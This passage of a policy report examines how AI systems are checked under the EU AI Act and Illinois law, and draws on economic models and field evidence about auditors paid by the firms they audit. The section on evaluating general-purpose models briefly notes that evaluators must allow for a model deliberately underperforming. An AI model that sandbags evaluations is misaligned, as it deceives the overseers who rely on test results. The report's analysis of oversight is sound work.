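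A public authority has to confirm all this before the body starts work. Article 30 allows member states to notify only bodies that satisfy Article 31 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*). Jacobs and colleagues describe accreditation as the preferred way for a body to prove its competence, although the Act also accepts other documentary evidence. Europe's accreditation bodies favour ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for work under Annex VII.

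Supervision of notified bodies continues after designation. National authorities can suspend or withdraw a designation, and Article 37 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to investigate where there are reasons to doubt a body's competence. Notified bodies, unlike auditors in Illinois, can also be fined under the Act.

The Act mostly sets a standard for the organisation that does the check, rather than for the quality of the check. Article 31 requires the organisation to be well run, well staffed and independent, but an organisation could meet all of these requirements without ever having found a fault in an AI system. Annex VII comes closest to a standard for the check itself. It goes further than any of the American laws by requiring the organisation to run its own tests when the company's are poor, but the organisation decides whether they are poor and how much testing is enough.

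None of these provisions requires a notified body to pass a proficiency test. The Act leaves accreditors to decide whether to require one. Even when a notified body is independent of the company's owners, the company still chooses and pays it. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies with contracts of this kind. Notified bodies for medical devices, which work under similar rules, have certified products that later proved dangerous.

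### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

EU product laws usually state broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not.

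These standards should contain most of the detail that the AI Act leaves open. The Commission has asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment itself. The draft conformity assessment standard, prEN 18285, covers the phases of an assessment, the types of evidence and the roles of those involved, according to VDE, a German engineering association that also runs a testing business. A detailed version could reduce differences in how thoroughly testers check a system, such as between the tester who tries 3,000 faces and the one who tries 300,000.

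Work on the standards is late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) reported in February that work had sped up considerably. That month, however, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had cited none of the standards because they were still in development. In July the EU's legislators were still giving the delay as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

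Until the Commission cites a standard, no numerical threshold carries a presumption of conformity. The first standards may contain few thresholds, because they have to cover hiring tools, exam software and face recognition, and a single error rate for all of these would make little sense. They are more likely to set out how a maker should choose, measure and document a threshold, which would still make a badly chosen measure easier to challenge. A later standard for one type of system, such as face recognition at a distance, could set a numerical threshold.

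The standards will determine much of what the law means in practice, so it matters who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and their committees' minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that the standards organisations were responsible for drafting and that it could not interfere with technical content if a standard met its legal objectives. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

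The Commission does have some control over the standards. Seven of its officials have registered as observers on the AI committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can refuse to cite an inadequate standard, and member states or the European Parliament can object to one it has cited.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She concluded that the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before approval and that the Commission was working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards organisations more open, and suggested how. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the companies with the most to gain from loose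 standards can still send experts whose affiliations the public cannot easily find out.

### The postponement and the shortage of notified bodies

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. Annex III systems, including the hiring tool and the stadium cameras, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. According to the regulation's preamble, the main reasons were delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, and keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without justification.

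The Commission had first proposed tying the start date to the standards. Once it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, the rules would have applied after six months for Annex III systems and after twelve months for products, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the technology trade association CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates, while SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the link to standards. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year.

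Parliament approved the final version, with fixed dates, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules will therefore start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. In that case, makers of biometric systems would all need a notified body at once, unless the Commission had issued common specifications.

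The delay also exempts more systems. A company that puts even one unit of a system on the market before the rules start can generally keep selling that model without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could avoid the procedure for years, while an identical one launched a month later could not. Makers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

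It is unclear how many AI notified bodies member states had designated by late 2026. In March, Niestadt listed delays in designating them among the critical bottlenecks, but neither Niestadt nor the July regulation gave a number. Many of the European Union's July changes were meant to speed up designation. An organisation that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law can now submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the product law provides for that. Organisations that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them for 18 months, provided the authorities have already examined their independence and competence. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

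The 18-month period ends about six months before the AI rules for products begin, so the temporary power mainly helps companies that want an early assessment. If many organisations apply just before the deadline, national authorities will have about six months to process their applications.

The regulation also lists codes for what a notified body is competent to assess. To assess the stadium cameras, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video. Another code covers new technologies, including AI agents. The codes should stop an expert in medical databases from certifying face recognition, but a weak assessor can still hold the right code because the codes only describe which subjects a body may cover.

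Two other changes do more to improve the quality of the check. Jacobs and colleagues had found that several of the procedures used for products did not include an audit of the maker's quality management system. A week after their article appeared, the EU published the amended Article 43, which adds such an audit and continued surveillance for AI in these products.

The other change affects who picks the checker. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or a system forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, the Commission's AI Office will generally take charge of any outside assessment that Article 43 requires. The company applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it at once if the body performs badly. The company still pays the notified body directly, but the body has less reason to please the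 company because the Commission assigns the job. The change will affect few systems, since most products fall outside it and biometrics are the only part of Annex III that may need outside assessment.

### Evaluations of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies such as OpenAI and Google build chatbots on. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate any such model that poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The evaluation involves no notified body, certificate or CE mark. The duty began in August 2025, the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later, and the July regulation did not postpone it.

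The developer must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, also called red-teaming. The requirement usefully rises as methods improve, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027. But the wording has meaning only if people agree on which methods are best and somebody has standardised them, and neither has happened for most serious risks.

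A Code of Practice published in July 2025 adds some detail. Its safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility. Evaluators must try hard to bring out a model's full abilities, including by allowing for the chance that it underperforms on purpose. They must also have adequate time, and the code gives 20 working days as an example for most risks and methods. These requirements are much more specific than anything in the Illinois law.

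Developers that sign the code must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of evaluating models, and suitable information security. A developer may go without them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It may also do so if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

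The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse. The developer also makes the first judgement about who is qualified. The AI Office can question that judgement, and under Article 92 the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If the Commission used this power regularly, developers would have a strong reason not to file weak evaluations.

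Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. The July regulation's preamble describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that following one does not create a presumption of conformity. Following a harmonised standard for evaluating these models would create that presumption.

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed a dedicated EU taskforce to produce standards faster. It would sit within the institutions the AI Act had set up, and would develop and update standards for evaluating general-purpose models. They named four qualities an evaluation should have. Three of these (internal validity, external validity and reproducibility) now appear in the code. The fourth is portability, roughly whether an evaluation works in settings other than the one it was built for.

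A standing taskforce could revise its methods more quickly than CEN and CENELEC, whose delays have already helped to push back the high-risk rules. But it would need testers who understand the newest models, and many of them work for the developers or for firms that depend on developers for access. Even better methods would not determine how much risk is acceptable, because the code lets each developer set its own criteria. Two companies could run the same evaluation, get the same worrying result and decide differently about release.

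## Economic models of a market for required checks

Economists have studied markets with hidden quality since the 1970s, mainly with used cars, repairs and credit ratings in mind. Their models show which assumptions lead to weak checks and what would have to change to prevent them, but cannot predict how often an AI company will buy a weak check to satisfy a legal requirement.

### From used cars to legal mandates

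In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose half the used cars for sale are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer choosing at random will pay at most $7,000. If the owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they withdraw, and buyers who realise this will pay only $4,000. The same could happen in a market for AI testers. If clients could not tell careful testers from careless ones, they would pay both the same fee, and the careful testers, whose work costs more, would leave.

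The buyer of a credence good may never find out whether it was worth buying, whereas a car buyer later learns whether the car was a lemon. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who introduced the idea in 1973, gave the example of removing an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased. Similarly, a developer with a clean test report may never find out whether the system had no defects or the tester missed them.

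In both theories the buyer wants quality and worries about being cheated, but a legal mandate changes what the buyer wants. A developer buys a voluntary check to learn something or to persuade customers. It buys a required check partly because selling without one is illegal, a reason that holds even if nobody learns anything from the result. The developer may therefore choose a check because it is weak. Better information about checkers, the usual remedy for a lemons problem, could then help developers find the most lenient ones.

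### A worked example

Suppose a defect is present in an AI system with probability 0.2, and that a flagged defect costs the developer $5 million in repairs and delay. A strict checker charges $400,000 and finds 80% of defects. A lax one charges $40,000 and finds 10%. Before any liability, the developer's expected cost is the fee plus the chance of a flag times $5 million:

- Strict: $400,000 + 0.2 × 0.8 × $5 million = $1.2 million
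- Lax: $40,000 + 0.2 × 0.1 × $5 million = $140,000

The lax checker saves the developer $1.06 million, of which $360,000 comes from its lower fee and $700,000 from its finding fewer defects. A subsidy that made the two fees equal would therefore remove only about a third of the saving.

Liability gives the developer a reason to choose the strict checker. The strict checker leaves a 4% chance of an undetected defect and the lax one an 18% chance, a difference of 14 percentage points. The developer will therefore prefer the strict checker only if it expects to bear more than about $7.6 million ($1.06 million ÷ 0.14) for each missed defect.

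That figure is what the developer expects to pay, which may be far less than the harm. If a missed defect caused other people $50 million of damage, the strict check would prevent $7 million of expected harm for an extra $1.06 million. The developer would still choose the lax check if it expected to pay for less than about 15% of the damage, perhaps because few victims could prove what caused their injuries.

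| What the developer expects | Cost with the strict checker | Cost with the lax checker |
|---|---|---|
| No liability and no inspection of checkers | $1.20 million | $0.14 million |
| To bear $2 million per missed defect | $1.28 million | $0.50 million |
| To bear $10 million per missed defect | $1.60 million | $1.94 million |
| No liability, but inspectors catch 1 in 10 lax checks and fine the checker $12 million | $1.20 million | $1.34 million |

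A minimum detection rate would remove the lax checker from the market, but developers would look for the cheapest checker that met the minimum. Suppose the law required checkers to find half of all defects, and a third checker found exactly half for $200,000. The developer's expected cost would be $700,000, still well below the cost of the strict checker. The chance of a missed defect would fall from 18% to 10%, and regulators would have to require 80% detection to bring it down to 4%.

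They would also have to measure it. If an examiner planted ten defects and required a checker to find at least five, the lax checker would pass about 0.2% of the time and the strict one about 99% of the time. A short test is much less reliable near the threshold, since a checker that finds 40% of defects would pass about 37% of the time. A checker could also work more carefully during the examination than it does for clients.

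Inspection addresses that last problem, but the penalties must be large. A lax checker that expects fines can raise its fee to cover them, and the developer will pay the higher fee as long as the increase is below $1.06 million. If inspectors catch 1 lax check in 10, the penalty must therefore exceed $10.6 million. A small testing firm could not pay that much, and losing its licence might cost it less than $10.6 million.

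Inspectors also need a way to recognise a lax check. If they repeated the work to the strict standard and looked for missed defects, they would expose a lax check only about 14% of the time, because most systems have no defect to miss. They would learn more from the checker's records of the work, or from planting defects themselves.

With these invented numbers, a lax audit saves the company slightly more than $1 million, Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation. Even if the company were certain to pay that fine, it would still save money by choosing the lax audit, unless it then had to buy a strict one as well.

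### Why a certifier may reveal very little

The lax checker in the example is bad at finding defects. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that a certifier might reveal almost nothing even if it could measure quality perfectly. In the model, sellers know the quality of their products but cannot prove it themselves. A single certifier can learn the quality and commits in advance to a rule for what it will disclose. Its most profitable rule is to reveal only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

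Suppose AI systems are worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to customers, with an average of $50, and the certifier charges just under $50 for a certificate that means only "worth more than $0". Customers assume that a system without a certificate is worthless and offer nothing for it. Nearly every seller therefore buys the certificate, customers pay $50 for a certified system, and the certifier keeps almost all of it, though customers know no more than they did before. Quesada and Peyrache, in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, note that such a certifier adds nothing to the total gains from trade if customers care only about average value.

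In Lizzeri's market, suspicion forces sellers to buy the certificate. Under a mandate, the law does so directly, whether or not customers are suspicious.

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A rival certifier could offer the best sellers a certificate that sets them apart, and once those sellers had switched, the next best would want one too. This is less likely to happen when the law requires a check, because a developer with a good system gains from a more informative certificate only if customers or regulators treat it better than one that meets the minimum.

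Lizzeri assumed that sellers know their own quality, but an AI developer often does not know whether its model has a dangerous ability. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, studied a monopoly certifier serving sellers who only partly know their own quality. The certifier can reveal what sellers already know by offering several certificates at different prices and letting customers see which one each seller bought. It can also test the product to learn things nobody knew. They found that the certifier profits most by revealing everything the sellers know but limiting its testing, even though testing costs it nothing in the model.

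The reason is the certifier's pricing. A developer confident in its system gains more from a real test than a doubtful developer does, because it is more likely to pass. If the cheaper certificate included a good test, confident developers would be tempted to buy it, and the certifier would have to cut the price of the expensive one to keep them. It can avoid that loss by making the cheaper test less informative, or in some cases by not testing at all. This is the worse omission for safety, since a required evaluation should find dangers that the developer has overlooked. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should focus on getting certifiers to produce new information.

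Weak certificates can also affect product quality. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, Albano and Lizzeri model producers who choose how much to spend on quality and a monopoly certifier that gives noisy signals. The amount the certifier discloses strongly influences the quality producers choose. An AI company has less reason to pay for extra safety work if the certificate would look the same without it.

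### Competition and ratings shopping

Credit ratings are the closest well-studied parallel to a required AI check. A company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to rate the chance of default, and many investors rely on the result. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) use the growing complexity of assets to explain why shopping for ratings might do little harm for decades and then suddenly do a lot. In their model, the agencies are honest and their forecasts are right on average, but the issuer can choose to publish the most favorable one. Forecasts for a simple asset are close together, so the issuer gains little by choosing, but they spread out as assets become more complex, which puts the most favorable forecast further from the truth.

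The same would happen with safety scores. Suppose a chatbot's true score is 70 out of 100, and three unbiased testers each make a normally distributed error. The best of their three scores will average about 71.7 if the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and about 78.5 if the standard deviation is 10 points. New AI systems are hard to measure, so shopping could inflate their scores considerably. Customers who knew about the shopping could discount a published score, but there is no such adjustment under a law that accepts any report above 75.

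*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro 2010; *Journal of Finance* 2012) allows the agencies to be dishonest as well. Each agency receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good and then proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish that rating. Some investors recognize inflated ratings, while others believe them. An agency loses reputation if it gives a high rating to an investment that later defaults, so it weighs that risk against the fee.

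Bolton and colleagues found that, over a broad range of assumptions, a market with two rating agencies was less efficient than a monopoly, even though two agencies should give investors more information than one. With two agencies, the issuer had more chances to find a good rating and hide a bad one. Lizzeri's model gives the opposite result because its assumptions differ. Its certifiers are bound by the disclosure rules they announce, and customers draw the right conclusions from them. In the ratings model, agencies can distort their reports, issuers can suppress them and some investors are too trusting. A market for AI audits looks more like the ratings model if companies can hide unfavourable drafts.

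In this model, agencies inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting and when failures are less likely to damage an agency's reputation, as in a boom. Agencies are also more lenient with issuers who bring them a lot of business. The proposed remedy is to make issuers pay before they see the rating and to publish every rating they commission. Paying in advance removes the reward for inflating a rating, and publishing every rating stops issuers from shopping for the best one. But an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into its analysis, so Bolton and colleagues suggest oversight of its methods as well.

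### When the law rewards the rating itself

Regulators have often given highly rated bonds special treatment, for instance by letting banks hold less capital against them. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models the effect on ratings. In the model, an agency sells both information for investors and favourable treatment under the rules. A small regulatory reward can make ratings either more or less informative. It always increases the number of high ratings, and if the reward is large enough, the agency does better by giving high ratings than by investigating.

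Favorable regulatory treatment of highly rated bonds comes closest to the effect of a mandate, because investors may pay extra for such a bond even if they know the rating contains little information. The presumption of reasonable care in California's original SB 813 would have been a similar reward. A legal requirement offers permission to operate, which is a larger reward.

Efing (2013) modelled collusion between banks and rating agencies and found larger benefits when regulators kept the rules based on ratings and disciplined the agencies than when they abolished the regulatory reward for high ratings. For AI, that would mean keeping the required audit and punishing auditors who approve unsafe systems.

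### What can keep checks strict

Checkers may have good reasons to be strict even if the law does not require it. The oldest argument concerns reputation. As Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers*, an auditor with many clients has less to gain from one client's misconduct than that client does, and would risk its reputation with all the others by overlooking it.

The arithmetic in the worked example is the same whether the developer or the checker bears the loss, because a checker would charge the developer for the risk. Damage to the checker's reputation would be enough to make the strict check cheaper if it cost the checker an expected $7.6 million per missed defect. If the public traced only a quarter of missed defects back to the checker, its reputation would have to be worth about $30 million. A large accounting firm might well have that much to lose, but a ten-person testing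 company probably would not.

Langenbucher lists other ways reputation can fail. Outsiders may not notice bad work even afterwards, one client may pay enough to outweigh the others, and employees may profit from accommodating clients before the firm suffers. Scholars therefore disagree about how much liability to add. Some would hold auditors liable for negligence and rely on public supervision for the rest. Others want strict liability, usually capped, under which auditors pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. Langenbucher considers strict liability unsuitable for AI auditors and prefers accreditation, independence rules and disclosure of their methods.

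Insurers could also demand good checks. If the developer in the example were liable for the full $50 million of damage and had insured all of it, expected claims would be $9 million with the lax checker and $2 million with the strict one. A premium that reflected this difference would make the strict check much cheaper overall. This would work only if the insurer could tell the two checkers apart and the policy covered enough of the harm. If the policy stopped at $5 million and the developer could not pay any more, expected claims would differ by only $700,000, and the lax checker would again be cheaper overall.

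Customers can have the same effect if they care about safety and understand the reports. If ten hospitals would each pay $110,000 more for a strictly tested diagnostic system, the extra revenue would exceed the developer's saving. But the people a system harms are often not its customers. Employers buy hiring software, for example, but its mistakes harm the applicants who are wrongly rejected.

Letting sellers pay for certification can also have advantages. Stahl and Strausz (2017) compared certification bought by sellers with certification bought by buyers, and found that seller-bought certification can reveal more. When a seller could have bought a certificate and didn't, customers can infer that it probably has something to hide. They can't infer this from buyers' decisions, and a certifier that sells to buyers profits from keeping the market opaque. This finding weakens the general objection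 to checkers paid by those they check, but less so under a mandate, because every seller then has a certificate and customers can't learn anything from who chose to buy one.

Repeat business can sustain quality when the repeat customer wants accurate results. A regulator or an insurer that assigned hundreds of checks could compare the checkers' records and stop using the checkers that did poor work. When the developer decides whether to hire a checker again, repeat business may instead lower quality, as Bolton and colleagues found for large bond issuers.

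### Models made for AI

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market that would use competition to improve checks. Their first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, dates from December 2019. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose among them and switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because all of them would have to meet the government's target to be licensed.

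In the terms of the worked example, the licence combines a minimum detection rate with inspection. Companies would still buy the cheapest check that satisfied the law, but that check would have to meet the minimum rate, and competition would reward firms that found a less expensive way to reach it. The proposal therefore depends on measuring whether checks meet the target. A government can count accidents involving self-driving cars, but it cannot wait for biological attacks to happen and count those. Hadfield and Clark therefore suggest that an expert group assess red-teaming companies by whether their work "warrants high confidence" that a model would not help someone make a biological weapon. The experts would have to define that standard and keep revising it.

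Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the market could fail in several ways. Two or three AI companies might not provide enough work for competing regulators. A regulator might help its clients cheat, and a government might not spend enough to catch it. Supervision could be easier in one respect, since officials might have to watch five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. But officials would still need technical staff and would have to be willing to revoke licences.

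*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies to examine how governments might pay for good audits. Each auditor either invests in good tools, which catch 60% of unsafe companies in the main simulations, or saves the money and catches none. The companies see the auditor's choice, then decide whether to develop AI safely or cut corners to reach the market sooner. Over time, both groups copy whatever has worked best for others. Good tools cost auditors more than they bring in, and the government cannot tell in advance which auditors have them.

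Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not work. When auditors invest in good tools, companies notice and behave safely. The auditors then have nobody to catch and earn no bounties, so they stop investing, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour. An auditor whose tools deter misconduct then keeps its payment even if it never catches anyone. The payment needs to be slightly larger than the extra cost of a strict audit. If a strict audit costs $360,000 more than a lax one, and a lax auditor catches 10% of unsafe companies, the paper's formula gives a payment of about $364,000 per company audited. This assumes that the government eventually discovers every miss. If it discovered only half of them, the payment would have to roughly double.

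The scheme works best in the model's "dilemma zone", where cutting corners benefits the company but the risk is too high for society. Even there, some auditors remain bad. A government regulator with equally good tools would deter all the unsafe companies in that zone, but in the model it would also slow development where the risks were low enough for speed to be worthwhile. Private auditors slow such development less, because they stop investing when their audits don't change what companies do. If AI can do great harm to people outside the industry, the downside of too much regulation matters less.

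The simulation pairs companies with auditors and leaves out how auditors compete for clients, an important gap for a law like the one in Illinois. Bova and colleagues expect that in an open market companies would pay more to auditors they thought would be favourable, although some might pay for prestige instead. In the worked example, a developer would pay a lax checker up to $1.06 million more than the cost of its work. To keep auditors strict, the government might have to pay more than that amount, which is about three times the cost of the better work.

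## Experiments and market data on checkers paid by those they check

In most markets for required checks, every checked company chooses and pays its own checker, so researchers have nothing to compare the arrangement with. The best evidence on its effects comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the pollution regulator let four economists run a trial in which about half of the plants neither chose nor paid their checkers. Studies of car emissions tests, credit ratings and factory audits cover many more checks, but they rely on differences that arose without an experiment, so the cause is harder to establish.

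### The old audit market in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that was strict on paper. The High Court of Gujarat created it in 1996 to make up for the perceived failure of government inspections. Every year, plants that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

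The rules were much more specific than those in the Illinois AI law. Each pollutant had a numerical limit, such as 150 milligrams of soot and other particles per cubic metre of chimney gas. Each audit team needed four people with relevant science or engineering degrees, and the board had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor that filed inaccurate reports and void its reports on other plants.

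But the plants still chose and paid the auditors. Before the trial, auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants that stayed in the old system during the trial paid about 24,000 rupees on average. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported.

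Everyone involved seems to have known this. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. An industry group then unsuccessfully asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them.

### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 plants that needed this type of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

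1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
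4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants in the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with a second measurement under both systems.

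### The effect on reports and pollution

In the old system, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limit, but the true share was about 56%, according to the re-checks. Auditors therefore falsely reported compliance for almost 3 readings in 10. They also tended to report numbers just under the limit. For particles in chimney gas, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. In the re-checks, 59% of plants were over the limit.

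The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Its auditors still reported 39% of their particle readings as just under the limit, while the re-checks found 14% in that range.

Nine audit firms worked in both systems in the first year, and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at one in the old, so better auditors did not account for the improvement. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and stricter qualification rules would therefore have done little to improve their reports.

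About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but air pollution showed no clear change. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

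The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the size of the estimate depends on a few extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had a history of violations.

This pattern fits the way the board punished plants. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found it less than 50% over. An honest audit gave a plant a reason to clean up mainly if the board was likely to act on it.

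Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced benefits of about $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which changes the trial can separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the re-checks. Testing each one separately would have required many more plants.

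The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because the researchers did not randomise the bonus. They also found tentative signs that re-checks helped on their own. At plants in the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-checked one of their clients.

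A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little. Auditors in the new system earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking and analysing the samples properly cost an extra 26,000. Without re-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. Re-checks alone might also have had little effect, since a reputation for leniency would still have helped an auditor win new clients. The researchers combined the changes for these reasons, which are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

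In January 2015 the board reformed its audit system on the basis of the trial, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research. Auditors across Gujarat would be randomly assigned to plants and have their work double-checked. Conditions there were unusually favourable. 3ie credits the courts' long supervision of industrial pollution, citizen activism and broad agreement, even among plants and auditors, that the old system was failing. Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits could shrink over time, for example if the people re-checking the audits began to collude with the auditors.

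### Emissions tests in New York State

Private garages test cars' emissions in New York. The state licenses the garages, prescribes the test and sets its price. When Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied the market in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, a test was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages couldn't compete on price, but they could compete by passing cars that should have failed. This could be profitable, because a satisfied driver might bring in repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

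Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals within 0.2 miles passed more cars. After adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area and year, they found that each additional rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars failed, so this is equivalent to passing about 1 in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that, over the four years, nearby competition led garages to pass at least 39,000 cars that should have failed.

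Several comparisons suggest that the cause was leniency rather than some other difference between crowded and quiet areas:

- Some garages tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition did not raise the pass rate for their cars.
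- Competition mattered much more for cars that were easier to pass dishonestly.

The last comparison, between older and newer cars, is the most useful for lawmakers because a small change in the test seems to have removed much of the opportunity to compete through leniency. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks that the car completes only after more driving. The test allowed cars from model years 1996 to 2000 to have two incomplete self-checks and newer cars only one. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones. Newer cars also fail less often, which may explain part of the difference.

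With no rivals nearby, new garages were stricter than established ones, with a pass rate about 1 percentage point lower. But each additional rival raised a new garage's pass rate about four times as much as an established garage's.

Garages choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues cannot prove that competition caused the higher pass rates. Drivers also chose the garage in nearly every case, so the data show the effect of having more garages to choose from, but not the effect of removing the choice. Competition from nearby garages may explain only a small part of the total leniency. Earlier studies of an older exhaust test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

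In 2010, New York state officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, with at least one at every garage. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Some garages competed through leniency despite a detailed test, a fixed fee and regular inspections.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's expansion

Garages are mostly small businesses, and a large checker with a valuable reputation might behave better. Credit ratings are one way to test this. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had long dominated the business when a third agency, Fitch, began to expand in the 1990s. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than others.

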